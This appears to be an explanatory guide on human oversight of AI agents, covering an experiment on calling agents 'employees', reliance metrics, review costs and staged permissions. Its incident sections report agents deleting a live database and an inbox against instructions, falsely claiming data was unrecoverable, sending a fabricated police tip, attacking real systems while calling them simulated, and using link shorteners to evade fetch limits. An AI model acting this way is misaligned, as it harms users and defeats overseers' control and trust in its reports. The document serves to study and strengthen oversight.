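Suppose the drafts contain 20 errors, and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly. Precision is 8/12, recall is 8/20, and F1 is 0.50. Managers who thought a tool had written the drafts had a similar average F1, 0.48. Their average recall was 0.41, so they missed nearly six in ten errors even without any effect from calling the agent an employee.

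Managers then decided whether to ask someone else for an additional review. When nothing was at stake, 97% of the tool group said yes, which is not informative, so the researchers asked again with reward tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't request one kept the tickets they had. Under these terms, only 46% of the tool group asked for a review.

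Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the organization's leaders. In the tool group they gave themselves 59 points on average and the AI system 14.

### No average effect, and a large one in a subgroup

Across all 813 managers, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool did not significantly change any of these results. F1 fell by 0.3 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from a four-point loss to a three-point gain, so a large average effect is unlikely.

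The effects reported in the news come from managers who had said in the survey that their organization already listed agents on its org charts. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column shows how much the label's effect on these managers differed from its effect on the other managers.

| Measure | Effect of the AI employee label on all managers | Effect where agents are on charts | Difference between the two kinds of organization (95% interval) |
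|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.3 | −7, from 44 | −16 to −1 |
| Asked for costly review | +2 | +22, from 50% | +8 to +42 |
| Responsibility given to oneself | −1 | −9, from 51 | −20 to 0 |
| Responsibility given to the AI | +3 | +8, from 19 | −1 to +14 |

The rise in requests for review is the best supported of these results. The drop in F1 could be anywhere from trivial to serious, and the intervals for the effects on responsibility include zero.

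The intervals are wide because the subgroup is small. If 23% of the 813 managers had agents on their charts, that is about 187 managers, or 62 for each supposed author. Only 713 managers have an F1 score, which leaves about 55 per author. The finding that managers check an AI employee's work less carefully is therefore based on roughly 55 people who read about ALEX-3.

It also matters when the researchers chose this subgroup. If they had tried four unrelated ways of dividing the managers, the chance of at least one false positive on a given measure would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. The public part of the study's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the three accounts but does not mention organization charts. Heil writes in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a commentary on the newest version of the paper, that the split was not the main one the team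 had registered. Wiles and colleagues do have a reason for the split, since "AI employee" may sound like empty talk to a manager whose company has none.

They also tested whether some other difference between the managers could explain the pattern. It did not appear when they divided the managers by daily AI use, work in technology or company size. These checks make the explanation based on charts more credible, but they leave out other differences, such as seniority. Managers who reported agents on charts were less senior on average. Because the researchers assigned the labels at random, they can attribute the drop in this subgroup to the label, allowing for chance, but they can't be sure that the charts are why these managers reacted to it.

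Wiles and colleagues also reran the analysis with Alex, the human employee, as the baseline and again found a significant difference. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because it is the same regression written differently and gives identical figures for the subgroup. The separate estimates for Alex are more informative. Among managers with agents on their charts, F1 scores were five points higher when the drafts were attributed to Alex than when they were attributed to a tool, and there were fewer requests for review. Both estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that these managers check less carefully whenever a subordinate has done the work.

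In this subgroup, recall fell from about 37 errors in 100 to 30, so the number managers missed rose from 63 to 70, and most of those 70 would have been missed anyway. The drop sounds larger when described as "16% worse" than as an 11% increase in missed errors.

### Passing the work on

Whether the label leads to worse documents also depends on the second reviewer. Heil points out that the researchers did not observe the later review or the final quality. A rough calculation shows why that matters. Let c be the share of errors the manager catches, r the chance that a second person reviews the work, and d the share of the remaining errors that this person catches:

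total caught = c + (1 − c) × r × d

Assuming a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors the manager misses, the two labels lead to the same total. With the tool label, managers catch 37% of the errors and 50% of managers get a second review, which brings the total caught to 49%. With the AI employee label, managers catch only 30%, but 72% get a second review, and the total is again 49%. The 22 extra reviews per 100 managers would almost exactly make up for the weaker checking. If the second reviewer also relaxes because the author is an AI employee, and catches only 30%, the total drops to 45%.

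The requests were also more sensible than the press coverage suggests, because most of the managers' corrections were incomplete and the tickets rewarded them for recognizing this. O'Donnell (2026), for example, writes in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* that managers passed on questionable work "rather than trusting their own corrections". Wiles and colleagues measured how often managers' decisions about review matched their actual performance. Among managers with agents on their charts, the AI employee label raised this from roughly half the time to two thirds.

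These managers may have asked for another review because they knew they had checked badly, or because they wanted to share the blame. The newest version of the paper favours the second explanation, which it calls a "hot potato" effect, and notes that such a request "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone". The experiment cannot separate these motives, because either one could lead to the same request.

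### Responsibility that nobody can enforce

Wiles and colleagues attribute the weaker checking to a gap between the responsibility people perceive and the responsibility an organization can enforce. A company can train, discipline or dismiss a human employee, but it can't do these things to an agent in a way that would make anyone more careful. One manager told them that nobody would give the AI a poor review or withhold its bonus, but that a mistake is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

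The language people use can help open this gap. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to an error by asking why Kevin made it. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares this to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People normally blame themselves for their spreadsheet errors, but after a while they might be convinced that Steve made them. *Who Produces?*, a preprint on AI in office work, describes the same mismatch more generally, arguing that AI takes over the production of work but not accountability for it.

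On this account, managers can check less without trusting the agent more. The experiment offers some support, because managers with agents on their charts were not significantly more confident about signing off ALEX-3's drafts than a tool's. The account also does not require managers to believe that the agent is loyal or repays respect, and the researchers did not ask about either belief.

They also asked managers about responsibility only after the review. Managers who knew they had done a poor job may have given themselves fewer points because of it, so the weaker checking may have come first. Telling some managers beforehand that they would personally answer for ALEX-3's errors would test whether feeling less responsible leads to weaker checking. It would also test the remedy Wiles recommends, making one person the owner of each agent.

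Naming an owner on a chart may not be enough when errors are rare, because it doesn't set a penalty for missing them. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's argument that motivating people to oversee an AI system costs more as the system becomes more reliable. Suppose reading an email takes a dollar's worth of the owner's time and catches nine errors in ten. If one email in 100 is wrong, a purely self-interested owner will read them all only if each missed error costs that owner at least $111. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the figure is $1,111.

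### The label did not bring more authority

After the review, managers recommended how their company should use an assistant like the one they had worked with, from full autonomy to no use. In the tool group, 42.5% recommended giving it full or partial authority to make decisions. The AI employee label raised this by 5.6 percentage points, which is not significant (95% interval, −2 to +13). The estimate was about the same for managers with agents on their charts, though much less precise. This result got little attention, but it is the most relevant one for anyone deciding how much an agent may do.

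The question could detect a difference, since managers who thought they had worked with the human Alex were 23 points more likely to recommend decision authority than those who thought they had used a tool. Managers seem to treat giving authority to a human subordinate differently from giving it to a machine, even when the machine has a similar name and the same place on the chart. The label did raise the share who were comfortable with managing an AI employee by 11 points, from 58%, but managers showed no clear wish to let it decide more.

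In the earlier formula for errors that get through, N × p × (1 − c), the label had no clear effect on N, the number of actions the managers would hand over, but in some organizations it lowered c, the share of errors they caught. An agent can gain influence this way without anyone granting it more authority. Wiles and colleagues use the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who must approve every document but hardly reads them keeps formal authority and gives up much of the real authority. The agent still needs approval to act, but the manager stops few more of its errors than if it acted first and reported later.

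A recommendation in a survey is weaker evidence than a permission in a real system. The experiment also tested the label alone, whereas companies often grant authority along with it. Heath Ledger can schedule payments because someone gave it that power when creating the role. If agents on organization charts turn out to have more authority than other agents, the difference may come from the process of defining their jobs rather than from a change in what their managers believe.

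### How the finding lost its qualifications

In May 2026 the article in Harvard Business Review brought the study to a much wider audience. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), where Wiles's co-authors worked, published a summary saying that managers "identified 18% fewer errors" when AI was framed as an employee. The summary mentions "more than 1,200 managers" but not that the study found no average effect or that the drop was in a subgroup, so a reader would assume that the drop applied to all of them.

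| Account | Reported drop | To whom it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, March 2026 | 16% (F1 score) | Managers with agents on their charts |
| BCG's summary of the May article | 18% (errors found) | Managers in general |
| Newest version, as Heil reports it in November | 17% (errors found) | Managers with agents on their charts |

The percentages barely differ, and part of the gap may come from the choice of measure, since recall in the March paper fell by about 19%. Leaving out the subgroup changes the meaning far more than the small difference in percentages does. O'Donnell and Korn Ferry also presented the effect as general, while The Star, Krass and HCAMag reported that the label made little difference for most managers.

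Some claims about morale also changed. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports that participants who reviewed the AI employee's work were 7% more worried about AI replacing them and trusted their company's use of it 10% less. In the March paper, however, the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. Kropp and colleagues themselves list damage to professional identity and trust among the results of the randomized experiment, but the March paper reports these only as survey correlations. In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate reported more insecurity, less trust, and more optimism. These correlations may reflect other differences between companies, such as whether they are cutting jobs.

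### Managing agents like staff

Harvard Business Review warned readers against treating agents like employees six weeks after publishing the opposite advice. In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) argues that companies miss out on AI's value because they have not reorganized work around it. He recommends treating agents less like new technology and more like employees, with defined roles, clear limits, explicit accountability and regular evaluation. He says companies should write job descriptions that set out which decisions each agent can make, introduce agents gradually and assign human supervisors.

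Other advocates of the comparison make similar recommendations. *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members* (Telang, Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own digital identity, limited permissions, reliable data and fixed controls on what it can do. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern* adds a manager responsible for the agent's results and a quarterly review of its performance and permissions.

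The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wiles and colleagues also want an accountable owner for each agent and minimum standards for review. Kropp told Fortune that the team was telling companies to manage the changes in behaviour that follow from putting AI on their org charts or naming it, not to stop doing either. The two sides still disagree about whether the word "employee" helps people do these things.

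Fuller favors calling an agent an employee partly because it makes the agent's contribution easier to understand. A finance department already knows what a job description is, and whoever writes one for an agent must decide what it may do. That is an advantage over switching on a general-purpose tool and leaving everyone to work out its limits. He also expects better adoption, but he attributes this to presenting agents as solutions to particular frustrations at work, which a company could also do with a tool.

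In the experiment, calling the agent an employee did not raise managers' wish to adopt AI tools, but 89% of the tool group already wanted to, so there was little room for improvement. The experiment also did not test Fuller's whole proposal, because ALEX-3 had a job and a supervisor in the story but no performance record, agreed standards or consequences for the manager. A fair test would give some teams the full set of roles, limits and evaluations and others none, and would call the agent a tool in half of each group and an employee in the other half. If the benefits come from the management, teams with the full set should let through equally few errors under either label.

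Until someone runs that test, it is safest to adapt the practices used to supervise employees without calling agents employees. Most of these practices have a counterpart for agents, but none carries over completely.

| Practice for staff | Counterpart for an agent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Job description | A list of permitted tasks and limits | A written limit may not hold unless the software enforces it |
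| Probation | Drafts only, until there is a record on real work | A new version of the model can make the record out of date |
| Performance review | A scheduled count of errors and a check of permissions | The agent improves only if someone changes its instructions, tools or model |
| Line manager | A named person who answers for its mistakes | The manager cannot pass any of the consequences down |
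| Warning or dismissal | Fewer permissions, or a different product | The prospect gives the agent no reliable reason to take more care |

The accountant can do all of this in her own practice. She also has little reason to worry about calling her agent Alex, since the employee label had no detectable effect on error detection in the experiment where agents were not already on the organizational chart. The risk would grow if she hired an assistant and told him that Alex handled the client emails, because she and the assistant might each assume that the other was reading what Alex sent.

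## Detecting overreliance and correcting it

An accountant who approves nearly everything her agent prepares may be judging well, because nearly all of it is right, or she may have stopped reading it. To tell the difference, someone has to determine which of the agent's actions were right, then count separately how often she approved the right ones and the wrong ones.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

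Two shares describe how well a person relies on an agent:

share of wrong outputs accepted = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

share of right outputs rejected = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Accepting many wrong outputs suggests overreliance, and rejecting many right ones suggests underreliance. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that a test must check for both. Someone who rejects everything catches every error but gets no work out of the agent.

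An approval rate combines the two shares. Suppose two people review the same 100 actions, 10 of which are wrong, and each approves 90.

| | Reads each action | Rejects every tenth action unread |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions approved | 85 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong actions approved | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 90% |
| Share of wrong outputs accepted | 50% | 90% |
| Share of right outputs rejected | 6% | 10% |

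The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users therefore can't show how carefully they read.

Asking people how much they trust an AI agent isn't enough to detect overreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Twenty of the experiments also collected ratings of trust, confidence and the like, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that these ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. A person can report great trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

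Agreement also makes the two shares hard to interpret. When the accountant approves a correct date, she may have checked it or accepted it unread. Most of the 22 experiments therefore asked people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible results when the person and the AI disagree at first.

| Person's first judgment | AI's advice | Final decision | Name |
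|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

This method shows whether the AI sways people for better or worse, but it leaves out cases in which the person and the AI make the same mistake. Those errors still reach clients, so the share of wrong outputs that people accept is the better figure for deciding how much authority to grant the AI.

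That share can still overstate overreliance in the strict sense, which covers only errors that a reasonable check would have caught. An office can avoid this by planting such errors. A colleague changes a date or swaps an attachment in some of the drafts, keeps a list of the changes, and makes sure the software cannot send the altered drafts. Planting errors is also faster, since the accountant would need about a year to collect 100 real ones at two a week.

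She needs a fair number of planted errors. If she catches half of 20, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or 11 percentage points, so her true catch rate could be from about 28% to 72%. With 100 planted errors, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. Even then, the test may overstate her usual catch rate, since people who know that someone is planting errors may read more carefully than usual.

### When review pays

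Suppose the accountant's agent also enters invoices for a client, and 10 of 100 entries are wrong. Each wrong entry that gets through costs $500 to fix, and each review takes $20 worth of her time.

| Share of errors she catches | Cost of reviewing | Cost of missed errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 35% | $2,000 | $3,250 | $5,250 |
| 40% | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |
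| 50% | $2,000 | $2,500 | $4,500 |

Reviewing everything pays only if she catches more than 40% of the errors. In the notation used earlier for the accountant's emails, the break-even catch rate is:

c* = t / (p × H) = 20 / (0.1 × 500) = 40%

The formula assumes that she can't repair any of the damage later. If a daily report would let her undo a fifth of it, the break-even rate rises to 60%, because review then has to beat a cheaper alternative. False alarms also raise the rate. Without the report, if she wrongly rejects five correct entries and spends $50 redoing each, review costs another $250 and the break-even rate is 45%.

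If she believes the agent is loyal, she could become less attentive and her catch rate could fall below the break-even point. If she still opens every entry but expects it to be right, her catch rate might fall from 50% to 35%. She would then be spending $2,000 on reviews that prevent $1,750 of harm. Nobody has measured how a belief in loyalty affects catch rates. The closest evidence is the experiment with ALEX-3, where the employee label lowered the share of errors caught, but only among managers whose companies already listed agents on their org charts.

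The same belief could also distort her estimate of p. If she thinks a loyal agent gets only five entries in 100 wrong, she will expect to lose $2,500 without review and $3,250 with it, even at a catch rate of 50%. She will stop reviewing, which is reasonable given her estimate, but her real costs will rise from $4,500 to $5,000.

The agent's mistakes should correct that estimate, but she may explain them away. Viana and colleagues cite research that found users forgive errors more readily when they see a system as a social actor capable of "missteps". They add that such users can then tolerate evidence that should make them reconsider the system's reliability.

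Review can still be worthwhile when the catch rate is below the line. If skimming takes half the time and catches 35% of the errors, the total cost is $4,250, which is less than that of careful reading. She could also read only the entries most likely to be wrong. If the 20 riskiest entries contain six of the ten errors and she catches half of those, she pays $400 for review and $3,500 for missed errors, or $3,900 in all. The worst option is to spend the full time on every entry without paying attention.

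### Three failures and the motives people saw in them

In one of the best-known AI agent failures of 2025, an agent on Replit, a service where people build software by describing it to an agent, deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using the agent to build an app. He had declared a freeze on code changes and, by SaaStr's count, given eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr says the agent had direct access to the live database, and admits it had never imagined that the test and live versions of the app would share one.

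Lemkin then questioned the agent, which called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had "panicked", according to screenshots described in SFist (2025). SaaStr's account partly explains the incident the same way, reporting that the AI "panicked" when its database queries came back empty and then ran destructive commands. But Lemkin also wrote, in a message quoted by The Stack, "I understand Replit is a tool, with flaws like every tool," before asking how anyone could use it if it ignored all orders.

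The agent also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that the restoration worked. SaaStr treats the false statement as deception, though The Register's article also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. An agent that lacks the right information can give a confident wrong answer without intending to hide anything.

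In February 2026, the agent OpenClaw was able to delete email from Summer Yue's inbox but did not have her permission to do so. In her explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue says she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on her test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room. Yue concluded that her instruction was lost in the process.

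A screenshot shows Yue trying to stop the agent from her phone, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept deleting. One of its commands included the note "Nuclear option", a common phrase among programmers for a drastic last resort, though it sounds vindictive. The Daily Star wrote in its headline that the agent had gone "rogue". Yue blamed compaction and called the episode a "rookie mistake", and Goldman reports that she admitted to overconfidence. Her account is more useful than the headline because it identifies something she can change, such as where the software stores the instruction, but nobody has published a test of her diagnosis.

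The most recent case is in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), which lists four kinds of model behaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

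In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, with no person approving each step. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to a report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

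The police treated the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the action "unintended" and pointed to the gap in the instructions. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) filed the story under a joke about an "AI alibi", as if the model had something to hide. The model may have sent the tip simply because its task was to use whatever the page offered, and the page offered a tip form. This explanation is also a guess, but it suggests a practical remedy, which is to keep such tests off real websites. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring works.

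### What a confession is worth

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates the answer in the same way as any other text. If the agent has deleted a database and the user is angry, a likely continuation of the conversation is an apology that gives a human reason for the deletion. The model has no recording of its earlier computation to consult. It can reread what it wrote, which the user can also do.

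In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests because someone had mistakenly left an internet connection open. The models had described their surroundings as a simulation, so the company concluded that they believed it. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

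The assessment gives several reasons for doubt. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, described most of the evidence it encountered as part of the simulation and clearly recognised it as real in about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed other copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be doing real harm. It admitted this possibility 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when they described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read.

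The model's answers shifted when it was challenged. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was carrying on, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less. In 56% of such exchanges, it withdrew its earlier admission. An AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed this incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

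These questions were put to a model during a hacking exercise, so they are only indirect evidence about an office agent's apology the next day. Anthropic also still relies more on models' written reasoning and answers than on its newer techniques, because researchers have the most experience interpreting what models write. An agent's explanation is therefore worth reading as a lead. Logs can be used to check an agent's claim that it ran a particular command, but not its claim that it panicked.

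Rerunning the task with one thing changed gives better evidence than questioning the model. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the researchers added clues that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model mentioned this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan about as often as before. Questioning the model would not have shown that what it wrote changed while what it did stayed about the same.

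The accountant can do a simple version of this. If her agent writes to the wrong Mr. Jones, she can copy the conversation into a test account that can't send anything and run it ten times, then ten more with the client's full name in the request. If the error disappears when the full name is included, she has probably found the cause. She doesn't need to know whether the agent is sorry to fix it.

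### Changing the wording

The easiest remedy is to describe the agent in less humanlike terms. The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' test of the machine video, which made people less likely to accept self-contradictory answers but did not reduce their overall reliance. An office could call its agent "the scheduling software," for example, but it shouldn't expect people to catch many more errors as a result.

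Asking the agent to explain its work has had disappointing results, though it seems a more substantial change. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a 2021 experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong. Raees and Papangelis found no effect from several common kinds of explanation, or from showing people how uncertain the AI was.

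### Judging before looking

Forcing people to think before they accept an answer has better support. One way is to have them commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list such "cognitive forcing" among the few remedies with a positive effect. The evidence is limited because 20 of their 22 studies used novices and seven simulated the AI. The person also always made the final decision, so none of the results comes from an agent acting on its own.

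If the accountant had to work out every reply before reading her agent's draft, the agent would save her little time. Working out the reply first makes more sense for a sample of ordinary messages and for every message that could do serious harm. For example, she can look up the client's address herself before opening a draft that contains a tax return, then compare the two addresses. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining independent human and AI judgments can improve accuracy. For an agent's work, this would mean reading closely only where the two answers differ.

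Raees and Papangelis also list a second opinion as a helpful remedy, but it can lead people to rely on AI too little. In the quiz matches studied by Gor and colleagues, teams switched their answer 82% of the time when two AIs agreed on the correct one, but 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed and one was right. If one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team ignored the other's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement between the AIs also made teams more likely to abandon a correct answer when both AIs were wrong.

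Overall, the quiz teams had more trouble with underreliance than with overreliance. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right at first. Strong teams tended to rely on the AI too little and weak teams too much. Warning everybody to be more careful with the AI would have made some of the best players worse.

### Limits in software instead of requests

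A request not to do something is part of the text the model reads, so its effect can fade or vanish. Anthropic measured this by replaying the Mythos 5 run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of the replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. This was an extreme situation, but Yue's instruction and Lemkin's, which was in capital letters, had the same weakness.

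A limit in software doesn't depend on the model's memory. After the deletion, Replit announced that it would keep test and live databases separate and restrict its agent to the test version by default. SaaStr credits this change with preventing a repeat but doubts that Replit's new planning mode can enforce a code freeze. The accountant can do something similar by giving her agent email access that lets it create drafts but not send or delete anything.

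Some software limits rely on a model's judgment, which can be wrong. The screening in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three security incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. On artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the screening's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap.

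Screening should be judged by the same two measures as a human reviewer, but the share of harmless actions it blocks is harder to find. At Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the screening is useful, but many of those blocks could equally be false alarms. Users also tend to remove limits that interrupt them too often. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything.

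An agent may also find a way around a limit. One of the four behaviours in Anthropic's October report was using link-shortening services to evade restrictions on which pages Claude could fetch. Even a perfect limit only prevents certain kinds of action, so an agent that is allowed to move appointments can still move one to the wrong day.

### Widening authority in stages

SaaStr recommends giving agents few permissions at first and more as they prove reliable. It doesn't test this advice, and Yue's experience shows how the approach can fail. Her agent's good record came from an inbox too small to trigger compaction, and a record is evidence only about the same kind of work in the same conditions.

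The length of the record matters as well. If an agent makes no errors in n actions, its true error rate could still, at the usual 95% level of confidence, be as high as about:

3 / n

After 200 emails without a mistake, the accountant can therefore rule out an error rate above 1.5% but not one of 1%. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under the earlier assumptions about moving an appointment, requiring approval in advance is worthwhile only if the agent gets more than one move in five wrong. About 15 correct moves in a row make an error rate that high unlikely.

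For tax returns, an error does far more harm and she can't undo it, so approving each email is worth her time until the error rate falls below one in 18,000. To show that, she would need about 54,000 emails without an error. At 200 a week, that would take more than five years, and the vendor would have changed the model many times by then. When errors are rare and irreversible, no realistic track record justifies letting the agent act before a person approves.

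This approach can also lead to too little reliance. An accountant who demands 1,000 perfect appointments before she stops approving each one will waste many hours preventing a few minor mistakes.

### A named person responsible

At a trade show in March 2026, Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, used Yue's case to ask who answers for an agent's actions. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her describing companies that respond to a failure by saying "the algorithm did it". Crawford wants audits that trace what went wrong and who was responsible. This is a good argument for naming a responsible person, but no experiment has shown that a named person catches more errors.

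Designing the job well probably matters more than naming someone to do it. If the company blames this person for every error that gets through but ignores the correct actions they hold up, they can protect themselves by rejecting nearly everything. A fair assessment would count both. The person also needs the power to stop the agent and enough time to review its work. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic didn't notice the false tip for weeks, so naming someone would have helped only if that person had been checking what the model submitted.

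### Setting, reviewing and withdrawing authority

The procedure below puts software limits first because they don't depend on anyone's attention. It sets authority separately for each kind of action, so the same agent can have several levels at once.

1. **List the actions.** For each one, write down what a mistake would cost, how much of the damage someone could undo, and who outside the office would see it.

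2. **Remove what the agent doesn't need.** Take away permissions in the software before writing any instructions. If the agent should never delete email, its account shouldn't be able to.

3. **Write the instructions.** Include the facts that a stranger to the office would lack, and tell the agent to report and stop when it can't finish a task within the rules. Keep standing rules in the system prompt where the software allows it, and check whether they survive a very long conversation.

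4. **Name one person and test the stop button.** That person should be able to halt the agent from a phone, which Yue could not do.

5. **Start low.** Use "draft only" or "act after approval" on real work, including the awkward cases. Record the agent's errors, and have the reviewer write down their own answer first for a sample.

6. **Measure the reviewer too.** Plant errors, count the wrong outputs accepted and the right ones rejected, and compare the catch rate with the break-even rate. If it is too low, review fewer and riskier actions, or make each review quicker, before deciding to drop review.

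7. **Widen one action by one level.** Do this when the record is long enough for the harm involved. Keep approval for anything serious that nobody can undo.

8. **Measure again on fixed dates and after any change.** A new model, a new tool, a rewritten system prompt or a much larger inbox makes part of the old record out of date.

9. **Decide in advance what will reduce authority.** After a serious error, stop the agent, save the logs, and find out from the vendor's documentation or a technician what can be restored. Lower the level for that action at once, then rerun the task to look for the cause. Restore the old level only when a new record supports it, however good the agent's apology.

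For the accountant, the result might look like this:

| Action | Starting level | Limit in the software | When to go one level higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move an appointment | Act after approval | Can edit only her calendar | After about 15 varied moves without an error |
| Answer a routine question | Draft only | Cannot add attachments | When her edits no longer correct any facts |
| Send a tax return | Draft only | Cannot send email with attachments | Never, on any record she could realistically collect |
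| Tidy the inbox | Draft only | Cannot delete email | After a month on the real inbox, and then only to archive |

Courtesy is a matter of wording, so it belongs in the third step. The accountant can write her instructions politely because she prefers to, or because a test on her own requests showed that it helped, and she has good reason to leave out threats. If polite wording reduces the agent's errors, she will see the improvement in the record she collects in the fifth step and can grant authority based on that record. She shouldn't grant extra authority or skip a check because she has been polite to the agent.
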